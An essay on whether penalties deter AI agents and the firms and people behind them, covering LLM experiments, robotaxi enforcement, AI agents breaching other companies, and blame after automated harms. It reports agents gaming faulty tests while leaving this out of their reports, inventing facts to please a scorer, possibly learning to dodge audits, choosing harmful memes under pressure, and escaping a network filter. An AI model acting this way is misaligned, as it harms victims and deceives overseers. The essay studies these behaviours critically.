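A penalty for poor results can make an agent less careful, much as strong incentives on one measured task lead employees to neglect others. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) had ten models invest in internet memes in a simulated market. Harmful memes, such as those with slurs or fabricated claims, often had the highest potential earnings, but moderators removed 30 percent of them, and the prompt warned of removal. When agents also had to reach a financial target to stay in the market, every model chose harmful memes more often, by 15 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 chose them 39 percent of the time without the target and 61 percent with it.

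The moderators' removals did not seem to deter the agents, since harmful choices stayed frequent in the rounds after a removal. But this evidence is limited, because the agents that chose harmful memes most often also had the most removals, so they would account for most of those rounds whether or not removals had some deterrent effect. An agent could also accept occasional removals if it expected harmful memes to be profitable overall. That would have been a mistake in competitive markets, where the more ethical agents finished ahead.

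The agents also became less open about harm. Models called 88 percent of 92 memes harmful when judging them outside the market, but acknowledged harm for 53 percent of the same memes when inside the market and under pressure. Sakib and colleagues then had three models advise a client instead of investing for themselves. The advisers mentioned harm more often but also chose harmful memes more often, by 9 points. A stake of their own may therefore have made the models slightly more careful and less candid, as one would expect a sanction to do to people. Three models in one simulation are too few to rely on, and advising a client differs from investing in other ways.

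The evidence on threats to an agent's survival is mixed. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) reports that models managing a company's finances may take risky actions when they face shutdown, while the coding agents in Ozer and Nti's study did not cheat more when threatened. None of these experiments rewards safe conduct with survival, which a well-aimed sanction would do.

### Agents that can punish one another

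People in groups often pay to punish those who don't do their share. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do too by having seven copies of a model play a game for 15 rounds. Each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If all seven shared a pool, each token contributed brought the group 1.6 tokens but returned only about 0.23 to its contributor, so a selfish player would contribute nothing.

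Players also chose between a group with sanctions and a group without them. In the group with sanctions, a player could spend one token to take three from another player or to give another player one. The results below compare some of the models with people in an earlier experiment:

| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Punishments for each reward |
|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0.06 |
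| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 |

Llama contributed as much as people did but hardly punished anyone, so actual punishment can't have kept its contributions high. o1-mini, which works through a problem before answering, usually joined the group without sanctions and contributed little. One of its explanations was that nothing there enforced cooperation, so keeping its tokens earned it the most. It seems to have calculated its payoff, which suggests that a credible penalty might have changed its choice, but it mostly avoided the group where it could have been penalized.

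These models are old, but the newer evidence is no more encouraging for punishment. In a similar game in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), adding a punishment stage did not increase cooperation at any model size. Agents that were punished in one round were about as likely as others to punish in the next, so they did not retaliate either. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) found no sign of punishment in the notes of model traders in a simulated market. Some small models learned to respond to a rival's price cuts, but only after researchers trained them against scripted rivals.

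### Fines during training

The penalties described so far were words in a prompt or moves in a game, but a penalty during training changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the scoring program is easy to fool, the model learns to fool it. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), Wang, Du and colleagues trained small models with a scorer that favoured confident detail. After training, the models invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in at least 97 percent of tests.

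The researchers then let a more reliable scorer audit some answers at random during the training of one model. The audit replaced the inflated score with the better one and deducted a fine if the gap was large. They kept the expected fine the same throughout, so Becker's model predicts that every combination should work equally well. To measure the result, other AI models compared the trained model's answers with those it gave before this training:

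| Chance of an audit | Size of the fine | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6 percent |
| 2 percent | 50 | 67.2 percent |
| 20 percent | 5 | 71.4 percent |

Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones, as research on human offenders also tends to find, but probably for a different reason. When only a handful of answers receive a fine of 50, those few cases dominate the training and make it erratic. Training changes the model whether or not it expects an audit, whereas audits deter people only if they believe an inspector is likely to come.

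Fines added to the effect of correcting scores. At an audit rate of 5 percent, the share of wins rose to only 68.0 percent with corrections alone, compared with about 71 percent when fines were added. Wang and colleagues also tried auditing only suspicious answers, and found slightly more answers than expected just below the threshold for an audit. The excess was small and might be chance, but if real, it would mean that training can teach a model to evade predictable audits even if the model never plans to. The audited model had under 2 billion parameters, so larger models might respond differently.

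### Rewarding an honest account

Late in 2025, OpenAI reported a method that rewards a model for admitting what it did. *Split Personality Training* (2026) explains that the model completes its task and then writes a separate confession about its answer. The training rewards the confession for honesty, regardless of how well the model did the task. OpenAI reported that the confessions seldom missed misconduct.

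Suppose a completed task earns 10 points and an honest confession earns 5. A model that cheats and fools the task scorer gets 15 points if it confesses and 10 if it hides the cheating. Confessing earns more because the developer does not take back the 10 points. If the developer did, the model would get 5 for confessing and 10 for hiding, and training would push it towards concealment.

Pilots who report to NASA get a similar bargain, but the analogy fails in several ways:

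- The pilots' waiver excludes deliberate violations, while a model that cheats on purpose and confesses keeps its full reward. In the example, an honest failure followed by an honest account earns only 5 points, so the confession reward does nothing to discourage cheating.
- Pilots have to trust the promise of immunity. The model doesn't need to trust anyone, because the training shapes its habits directly.
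- NASA can accept a report without grading it. A confession scorer has to judge whether the account is true, and if it can't, it may reward whatever sounds candid, just as Wang and colleagues' scorer rewarded confident detail.

Training a model to be honest in some cases can also make it more honest in others. *Split Personality Training* describes another method, in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions became more willing to admit to hidden objectives in tests designed to draw these out. The paper warns that training the same model for both honesty and performance could, in theory, make it worse at its tasks. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) finds that models' disclosure of their own failures is unstable under reinforcement learning, and *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines when reinforcement learning teaches a model to make claims it can't support.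 Penalizing what a model discloses in its reasoning can make that reasoning less informative.

Operators could learn much from a confession that agents leave out of their final reports. In 97 percent of the 467 runs in which Ozer and Nti's agents cheated, the agent recognized in its reasoning that the test contradicted the specification, but only 30 percent of the final reports explained this clearly. Kimi usually explained it and asked for someone to correct the test, but an operator who read only Gemini's reports would never have learned of the problem.

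In the same study, the researchers tried something close to a no-blame rule. They told the agents that the specification took priority, that they should leave the faulty test failing, and that reporting the conflict was "an acceptable outcome". None of the seven models cheated in 280 runs, and they reported the conflict in 279. This clearer instruction achieved what the auditor's note and the threat of shutdown had not, but it settled which rule came first as well as making it safe to report, so the experiment can't show how much the reassurance contributed.

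## Sanctions on the companies and people behind an AI controller

Ozer and Nti's agents stopped cheating once they received clearer instructions. The people who run an AI agent write its instructions and decide what it may access, and courts and regulators can punish those people even though they can't punish the agent. But for a sanction on a company to change what its software does, someone has to hold the company liable, the liability has to change what its managers decide, the managers have to alter the software's design or permissions, and the alteration has to work.

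### From a lawsuit to a design change

A sanction on a human driver has a shorter distance to travel, though it can also fail:

| Step | How it can fail when software drives | When a person drives |
|---|---|---|
| Someone holds the right party liable | Several companies may have built and run the car, and the victim may be unable to prove that any of them was careless | The driver is at the wheel and carries a licence |
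| The liability costs that party something | Payment may come years later, an insurer may cover it, or the harm may exceed everything the company owns | An insurer may pay the victim, but the driver bears any ban or prison sentence |
| That party decides to act more safely | Managers may find it cheaper to pay, or may not know what to change | The driver may think the risk worth taking |
| Conduct on the road changes | The new software may not fix the fault | The driver may still make a slip |

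Identifying the responsible party is fairly easy while a handful of companies run their own fleets of driverless taxis. In Popular Science's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith warns that one company could develop the driving system, another could fit it to a car and a third could buy the car. Each could blame the others. Even with a single company, a victim who has to prove negligence may need to explain why the software acted as it did and what a more careful developer would have done, which even experts may not know.

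When sanctions fail at several steps, the effects multiply. Suppose an accident does 10,000,000 of harm. Victims win their case 40 percent of the time, the money is due five years later, and insurance covers nine-tenths of it. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the delay reduces the cost of a payment to about 62 percent of its face value. On average, the accident costs the company about 250,000, or 2.5 percent of the harm. A redesign that costs 50,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of the accident from 2 percent to 1 percent would prevent 100,000 of expected harm a year, but it would save the company only about 2,500 a year.

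If the insurer can see the redesign and lowers the premium to match, the saving rises to about 25,000, which is still too little. Such premiums are also hard to set when driverless cars move into new cities or new weather, because insurers have few past claims there. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) attempts to solve that problem. I invented the figures for the accident, and a real company would also lose customers, which a liability policy does not cover.

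How much a company has to change depends on what its agent can do. DeBardeleben expects that a company will need to change little if its agent only reads files, but that if the agent can change a simulation and submit the result, the company will need controls that stop a bad run and records that let people review it later.

A sanction on a company affects driving less directly than a fine for a human driver does. But if the company responds by fixing its software, the change affects every car it runs rather than one person's driving.

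### Traffic tickets for cars without drivers

Until July 2026, police in California could ticket a driverless car for parking illegally but not for a moving violation. A parking ticket goes to the car's registered owner, so the company would pay it, but a ticket for an illegal turn goes to the driver, and a driverless car has none. Late in 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, saw a taxi from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, make an illegal U-turn. According to Popular Science, the officers pulled the car over and reported a "glitch" to a Waymo employee through the car's speakers. They later explained that their citation books had no box for a robot, so they did not issue a ticket.

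Parking fines don't seem to have had much effect. Waymo received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, reports 4,178 for 2025 and 4,131 more by mid-July 2026, with fines totaling $957,008 for the two periods. The fleet was growing, so tickets per trip may not have risen. But the average fine was about $115, and a company whose passengers want a taxi at the door may treat that as a cost of doing business, as human delivery drivers who double-park probably do.

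Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance to its manufacturer. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) and a statement that the department gave to The Washington Times (2026) describe the procedure:

1. The officer can tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming. The officer then leaves it with the registration papers in the car or gives it to whoever the company sends.
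2. The company must pass the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marked the driving as dangerous to others.
3. The DMV investigates and decides what the company has to put right, if anything.
4. If the company can't put it right, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

The immediate effect of the notice is to give the regulator a record of violations that police previously had no clear way to document. The notice carries no fine or licence points. However, a company risks its permit just for failing to forward a notice, and the officer who wrote it knows it exists, so hiding a notice is riskier than hiding a near miss that nobody else saw.

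Matthew Raifman, who studies driverless cars at the University of California, Berkeley, compares the arrangement to the regulation of power plants. A plant that exceeds its pollution limits receives notices of violation, and the regulator can shut it down if the violations are serious enough.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces that the department can limit the size of a company's fleet and the locations, speeds or weather in which its cars may drive. Companies must clear their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order and report system failures and hard braking as well as collisions.

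### The freeway ban

In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways. Waymo's cars had driven into construction zones at least 13 times, and the company had already tried to fix the problem itself. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, it voluntarily stopped freeway trips in May, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July. Such a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, usually fixed with a software update.

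In early November, three Waymo taxis entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV changed Waymo's permit to ban its cars from California freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban.

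Waymo had a strong commercial reason to get its cars through construction zones and had changed the software, but the change did not work well enough. A heavier penalty could not have helped its engineers find what was wrong, but it might have persuaded the company to stay off the freeways until it had better evidence that the repair worked.

The ban avoided most of the weaknesses of a lawsuit. It came within about a week of the incidents, and the DMV did not have to wait for an injury or prove negligence. Liability insurance does not normally compensate a company for trips that a regulator forbids. The ban was also a form of removal, so it did not depend on deterring Waymo.

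Waymo then stopped freeway trips in other states too, where the DMV has no authority. It may have feared other regulators or lawsuits, or concluded from the incidents that its cars weren't ready. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company filed two more recalls on 19 November. They covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, which Waymo had finished updating on 6 November, before the ban. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy.

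Federal regulators are investigating a similar failure, in which Waymo's cars passed school buses with flashing red lights. Waymo updated its software late in 2025 to prevent this, but most of the known violations came after the update.

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, has faced the harshest consequences so far. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because it said the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with federal investigators. Its chief executive resigned, the company dismissed nine other executives, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

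Companies, like pilots, have a reason to leave things out of a report that could cost them their permits.

### Britain's answer

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, to take responsibility for how a self-driving car drives before the car can go on the road. The government must also be satisfied beforehand that the car can drive safely and legally.

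The person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, a court can't convict that person of offences that arise from the way it drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. The user-in-charge still has duties, such as insuring the car and taking over when it signals them to. The immunity ends when the time allowed for taking over runs out. A taxi that carries only passengers needs a licensed operator instead of a user-in-charge.

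If an authorized car drives badly, the government can order the company to correct the fault or make amends to those affected. It can also fine the company, or suspend or withdraw the authorization. A company that withholds safety information or gives false information commits a crime, which is more serious if somebody dies or is badly hurt as a result, and individual managers can also face prosecution. These criminal penalties target deception, which the threat of punishment can deter because it is usually deliberate.

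The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks, not to establish blame or liability. Other officials decide whether to punish anyone. This separation fits Leveson's view of investigations, but engineers may still be as guarded with an inspector as IFATCA advises air traffic controllers to be.

An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. When a self-driving car causes an accident, its insurer pays the victim, who doesn't have to prove that anyone was negligent. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Victims get paid sooner, and the insurer, which has lawyers and accident data, handles the difficult argument about the software.

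None of this has much of a track record yet. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

### Crash rates of a driver that cannot be punished

A Waymo taxi can't go to prison and doesn't fear injury, yet it seems to crash less often than people do. The main peer-reviewed evidence comes from Waymo's own researchers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an early study of 7.1 million miles without a human driver found 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury than a human benchmark and 55 percent fewer crashes reported to the police.

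*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) extended the work to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Single-vehicle crashes that caused an injury were also significantly rarer.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, has since made an independent comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the accounts of Waymo's crashes and counted only those that a person would typically report to the police. They have submitted the study to a journal, but it was still a preprint in July 2026. Carrier Management (2026) reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same places. At the human rate, there would have been about 200.

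Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91 percent less often than cars driven by people, and were hit from behind 40 percent less often. The second figure is evidence against the idea that cautious self-driving cars merely cause other drivers to crash into them.

Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo also had 88 percent fewer liability insurance claims for property damage than human drivers and 92 percent fewer for injury. Liability claims depend partly on who caused a crash, so other people's mistakes affect them less than they affect crash counts.

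There are several reasons to be careful with these figures:

- The cars did not drive everywhere that people do, and few of the miles in the published studies were on freeways, where Waymo later had trouble.
- The difference varied between cities. It was 76 percent in Phoenix, while AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports an exception for Texas, where Austin was the only city in the study.
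- People never report about half of all crashes to the police. The missing crashes make human drivers look safer than they are, so they may hide part of Waymo's advantage.
- Deaths are too rare to compare. American roads see a little more than one death per 100 million miles, and Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles only in February 2026.

Raw crash counts can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) found that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025. But Waymo had put more cars on the road, and its crash rate per mile was falling. Of the 186 crashes reported there by early October 2026, 82 happened while the Waymo was stopped.

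It is therefore fairly likely that an automated driver with nothing to lose can be safer, on many city streets, than people who risk their licences and their lives. Safe driving doesn't require fear of punishment. But the comparison can't show how much that fear improves human driving, because automated and human drivers differ in almost everything else. Waymo's car monitors every direction at once and never gets drunk, tired or distracted by a phone. Those advantages could easily outweigh a real loss of deterrence.

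The results also don't mean that sanctions are unnecessary for AI controllers in general. Waymo can be punished even though its cars can't, as the freeway ban showed. Its good record may be partly due to managers who know that the company could lose its permits after one terrible crash, as Cruise did. A better test would compare crash rates for similar driverless cars in places where their companies faced very different penalties.

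### When AI agents under test broke into other companies

Misconduct by an AI agent inside a computer network is harder to spot than a taxi running a red light, because no one is there to see it. The company whose agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 took several days to find out.

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's coverage date the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, and it then moved to contain them. Fear of a penalty could not have prompted OpenAI to respond sooner, because it didn't know the attack was its own.

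Hugging Face bore the immediate consequences, since it had to deal with the intrusion and reconstruct what the agents had done. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach in September. At the end of that month, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed a wider investigation of AI companies, which Axios reported had begun before OpenAI disclosed the incident.

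OpenAI therefore acted without waiting for an order, perhaps partly to avoid one. Its corrections, like Waymo's first repair, did not fully work. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a much broader pause.

Anthropic had a similar problem. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported, so the public learned of some of these events up to three months late. In August Anthropic said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training for several weeks, again without any reported order to do so.

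A person who broke into Hugging Face's servers on purpose could expect a criminal prosecution. When an AI agent breaks in, nobody may have intended it, a gap that Nerantzi and Sartor call hard AI crime. But DeBardeleben points out that people made the decisions that led to the break-in. OpenAI told the system to pursue advanced hacking, weakened its tendency to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. A sanction for careless testing could apply to those decisions without proof that the company wanted its agents to escape.

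### The nearest human

Individuals as well as companies may be punished for what an AI controller does. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

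One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots then made serious errors and lost control, but they had to take over suddenly, with confusing information, from a system that normally did most of the flying and left them little practice at flying by hand.

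The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving test car also fits the idea fairly well. In March 2018 a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and intervene, but had been looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but did not correctly recognize her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the software without allowing for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and had reduced the crew from two people to one.

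In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez, the safety driver, was charged with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. She was partly to blame, because her job was to watch the road and she chose to look at her phone. Punishing her might make other safety drivers put their phones away. But people who watch a machine that almost never fails tend to stop paying attention, and the safety board criticized Uber for doing too little about this. Only the company could redesign the software or put a second person back in the car.

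Blaming the nearest person can therefore prevent a sanction from leading to a better design, because the company's managers have less reason to change anything if the operator bears the penalty.

Requiring a human to approve an AI agent's actions, one of the precautions DeBardeleben recommends, could also leave someone to blame for changes they had too little time to check. If an agent proposes 400 changes in an eight-hour day and one scientist must approve each of them, the scientist has 72 seconds per change. If one of those changes ruins a simulation, the log will still show that the scientist approved it. Fear of blame might make the scientist reject anything unfamiliar, or approve everything and hope nothing goes wrong. A laboratory that wants a real check has to send the scientist fewer changes, with the evidence needed to judge them, and accept that some runs will finish late.

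DeBardeleben warns against treating the model as though it were the organization that had failed. That mistake lets the company avoid blame just as easily. Britain at least gives the "user-in-charge", the person in the seat of a self-driving car, immunity for the car's driving errors. Most people who supervise AI agents at work have no comparable protection.

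## What punishment is for when it does not prevent harm

People often punish for reasons that have little to do with the next accident. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, cites experiments in which people claimed to favour deterrence but in practice chose penalties that matched how blameworthy the offender was. Apart from prevention, a sanction can serve several purposes:

- Desert. Retributivists believe that wrongdoers should suffer a penalty in proportion to the wrong, simply because they deserve it.
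- Vindication. A conviction confirms to the victim that what happened was a wrong and not bad luck.
- Condemnation. A fine and a tax may cost the same, but only the fine tells everyone that the conduct was unacceptable.
- Repair. The victim may get money, a true account of events or an apology.

An insurer can repair a loss it had no part in causing, but a person deserves punishment only if they are culpable. On the standard Danaher adopts, culpability requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, so ordinary negligence is not enough.

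### The conviction of RaDonda Vaught

On 26 December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, had to give Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient, a sedative called Versed before a scan. Vaught typed "VE" into a computerized drug cabinet, but the cabinet listed Versed under its generic name, midazolam. She overrode the cabinet's restrictions, typed "VE" again and took the first drug on the list, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. She read the back of the vial but not the front. Murphey's heart stopped, and she died the next day.

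The hospital dismissed Vaught in January 2018, and the state nursing board revoked her licence in July 2021. In March 2022 a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

The conviction could do little to protect patients by removing Vaught from nursing, because she had already lost her job and licence. It might have made other nurses more careful to read the front of every vial, which they can choose to do, but it could not change the cabinet. Vaught testified that nurses used overrides every day, and said Murphey's care alone had needed at least 20 in three days. Outside experts agreed that overrides were common, but said vecuronium should not have been so easy to get, even with an override.

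Only the hospital could correct that, and the prosecutors did not charge the hospital. The law required it to report the error to regulators, but it had not done so, and it had told the county medical examiner that Murphey died of natural causes. In late 2018, after an anonymous tip, federal inspectors examined the death and threatened the hospital's Medicare payments, and the hospital then submitted a plan of correction. The conviction came more than three years later, so it can't have led to the plan.

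The case for the conviction is stronger as a matter of justice. The conviction put on public record that Murphey had died through somebody's fault, after the hospital had reported a natural death. The prosecutor's office said the case had always been about the neglect that killed her and was not an indictment of the nursing profession. The family's settlement with the hospital prevents them from disclosing details of her death, but at the sentencing her son Michael told the court that she had been a forgiving person who would not have wanted Vaught to go to jail.

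Whether Vaught deserved a conviction depends partly on which of her acts one considers. Using the override passes Reason's substitution test because many nurses in her place would have done the same, but failing to read the front of the vial probably does not, because most would probably have read it.

The American Nurses Association called the verdict a dangerous precedent, and other professional bodies warned that nurses would hide their mistakes. More than 200,000 people signed a petition for clemency. The warnings were predictions, but they fit what happened among Dutch air traffic controllers after the Schiphol prosecution. Vaught had told other staff which drug she had given and admitted her errors to investigators. A nurse deciding whether to do the same could reasonably see her case as a reason to keep quiet.

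### Nobody to punish

Vaught could at least stand trial. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) sets out his argument. The aircraft acts for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because of a malfunction. A human pilot who did this would face a charge of war crimes.

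Sparrow argues that neither the programmer nor the commanding officer can justly answer for the bombing, because neither fully controls a system that learns from experience and makes its own decisions. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The aircraft can't be responsible either, because only something that can be punished can be responsible, and a machine can't suffer. A just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, so Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

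Danaher applies a similar argument to everyday robots, but he considers what people want as well as what is just. When someone suffers harm, people look for a culprit who deserves punishment. As robots do more, they will cause more of the harm, even if each is safer than the person it replaces. The robots lack the mental capacities that culpability requires. Their makers often neither intended the harm nor took a reckless risk, and many will have contributed only a little to it. People will therefore want to punish someone when no one deserves it, a mismatch Danaher calls the retribution gap.

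He contrasts it with the easier problem of who pays the victim. Strict liability or an insurance fund would cover the victim's loss, but neither produces someone who deserves to suffer.

Danaher concedes that the retribution gap is not an injustice by retributivists' own standard, because nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. He worries that frustrated people may punish a programmer who took every reasonable precaution, or that a manufacturer may encourage them to blame the robot. The company's operator may also be blamed for a failure they had little control over, becoming what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Danaher also thinks the gap might make the public readier to listen to people who oppose retribution.

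One way to fill the gap is to borrow the military idea of command responsibility. The senior managers of a robotics company would accept in advance that they will answer for whatever its robots do. Knowing this would give them a reason to be careful and make punishing them fairer. But Danaher points to the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom an American tribunal condemned to death for crimes his troops committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about them. A rule that strict punishes people who may not deserve it, but relaxing it would leave some of the gap open.

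### Replies to the argument

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) summarizes Daniel Tigard's argument as a dilemma. If people can trace the harm to a responsible human, they can blame that human and there is no gap. If they can't, and the machine is not an appropriate target of blame either, nobody is responsible and the demand for a culprit is mistaken.

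This is a good reply to anyone who thinks justice requires punishment after every harm. But a mistaken demand for punishment can still lead people to punish the wrong person, so the mismatch that concerned Danaher in 2016 remains.

According to Champagne's *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but holds that these need not be a problem. Champagne replies that this makes no sense, since calling something a responsibility gap already implies that something is wrong. His objection is about what the words mean, and it can't show how much harm such gaps do.

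Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that self-driving cars and military robots act in collaboration with the people who start, supervise and manage them, not independently, which leaves much less room for gaps in responsibility. This account fits the Hugging Face break-in and the Uber crash well, since people's decisions led to both.

But the blame that people can trace may be too small for the harm. Suppose an agent does something that would get a person twenty years in prison, and its developer's only fault was a careless test. The developer may deserve only a fine, which will not satisfy a victim who wanted the twenty years.

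Another reply is to question the wish for retribution itself. In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020), Kraaijeveld classes retributive intuitions as deontological, meaning that they treat some acts as calling for a response whatever its consequences. He then applies a debunking argument to them, which means arguing that people would have these intuitions whether or not they were true. If the argument succeeds, people have less reason to act on their wish for retribution, though they may still feel it.

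In his 2022 paper, Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who both need it must fail one of them, and may feel guilty for years. Handing such decisions to a machine could spare people that guilt. He limits the argument to some tragic choices.

### What people say they want

These replies leave open how many people want to punish AI systems. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, asked 3,315 American residents to judge a harmful act in medicine or war. Each participant read about an AI program, a robot or a person, and gave ratings on a four-point scale from 0 to 3:

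| Average rating | Human | AI program or robot |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the harm | 2.34 | 1.48 |
| Deserves punishment | 2.41 | 1.42 |
| Aware of what it was doing | 1.92 | 0.54 |

On average, the participants wanted some punishment for machines they considered barely aware of their actions. But the average was just under the middle of the scale and the answers varied widely, so many people probably wanted little or no punishment.

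On another scale, from −2 to 2, participants mostly denied that punishing a machine would deter it (−0.75) or achieve retribution (−0.89). They thought it more likely that the machine would learn from its wrongdoing (0.55). But those who expected it to learn did not want more punishment than those who did not expect this. Participants also opposed letting machines own the assets they would need to pay a fine.

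Kneer and Christen turned Sparrow's story into an experiment with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Some read about a human pilot and others about an AI pilot. They rated the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human one, but in the United States and Germany its average rating was still clearly above the scale's midpoint. They held the commander more responsible for sending the AI than the human pilot. The combined rating for pilot and commander did not differ significantly between the two versions.

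People therefore seem to redistribute blame when a machine acts, rather than blame no one. Some of the blame moves to the commander, which may be appropriate, and some stays with the machine, which could help a company that wants its customers to blame the software. But the experiment used one extreme scenario and asked about responsibility, not punishment.

There is little research on what would satisfy someone harmed by an AI system. In *Till I can get my satisfaction*, Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) review the evidence and warn of a "satisfaction gap" between what the law does and what victims want. In one experiment they describe, people gave up part of their own reward to reduce that of a computer program that had divided money unfairly, though the participants later recognized that money means nothing to a computer. Ungless and colleagues also cite the legal scholar Christina Mulligan,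 who doubts that victims can simply choose to be satisfied when someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering is punished. If she is right, fining the developer may improve safety more than it satisfies the victim.

### Restorative justice at Mersey Care

Under Sidney Dekker's restorative approach, an organization responds to an incident by first asking who is hurt, what they need and who is obliged to meet those needs, rather than by looking for a culprit. In an ordinary just culture, the organization judges how bad the act was and what penalty fits.

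In the Nashville case, Murphey's family were hurt, and Vaught was too, in a different way. The family needed to know how Murphey had died. Vaught could tell them about the vial, but the hospital was obliged to correct what it had told the medical examiner and to make the cabinet safer. Dekker's questions draw attention to the hospital much sooner than the criminal trial did.

Mersey Care, a National Health Service trust in the Liverpool region with about 8,000 staff, adopted the approach in 2016. Before then, half of its clinical staff had said that they felt inhibited about speaking out after incidents. The trust stopped suspending staff unless there was evidence of a threat. It replaced investigations of supposed offenders with conversations among everyone involved, and removed judgmental language from its policies. Kaur, de Boer and colleagues (2019), in *Restorative Just Culture*, evaluated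 the results:

| Measure | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Disciplinary and suspension cases in two units | Fell from 66 to 37 | The trust had decided to suspend fewer people |
| Reports of adverse events | Rose by 7 to 18 percent a year from 2014 to 2017 | The period begins before the change |
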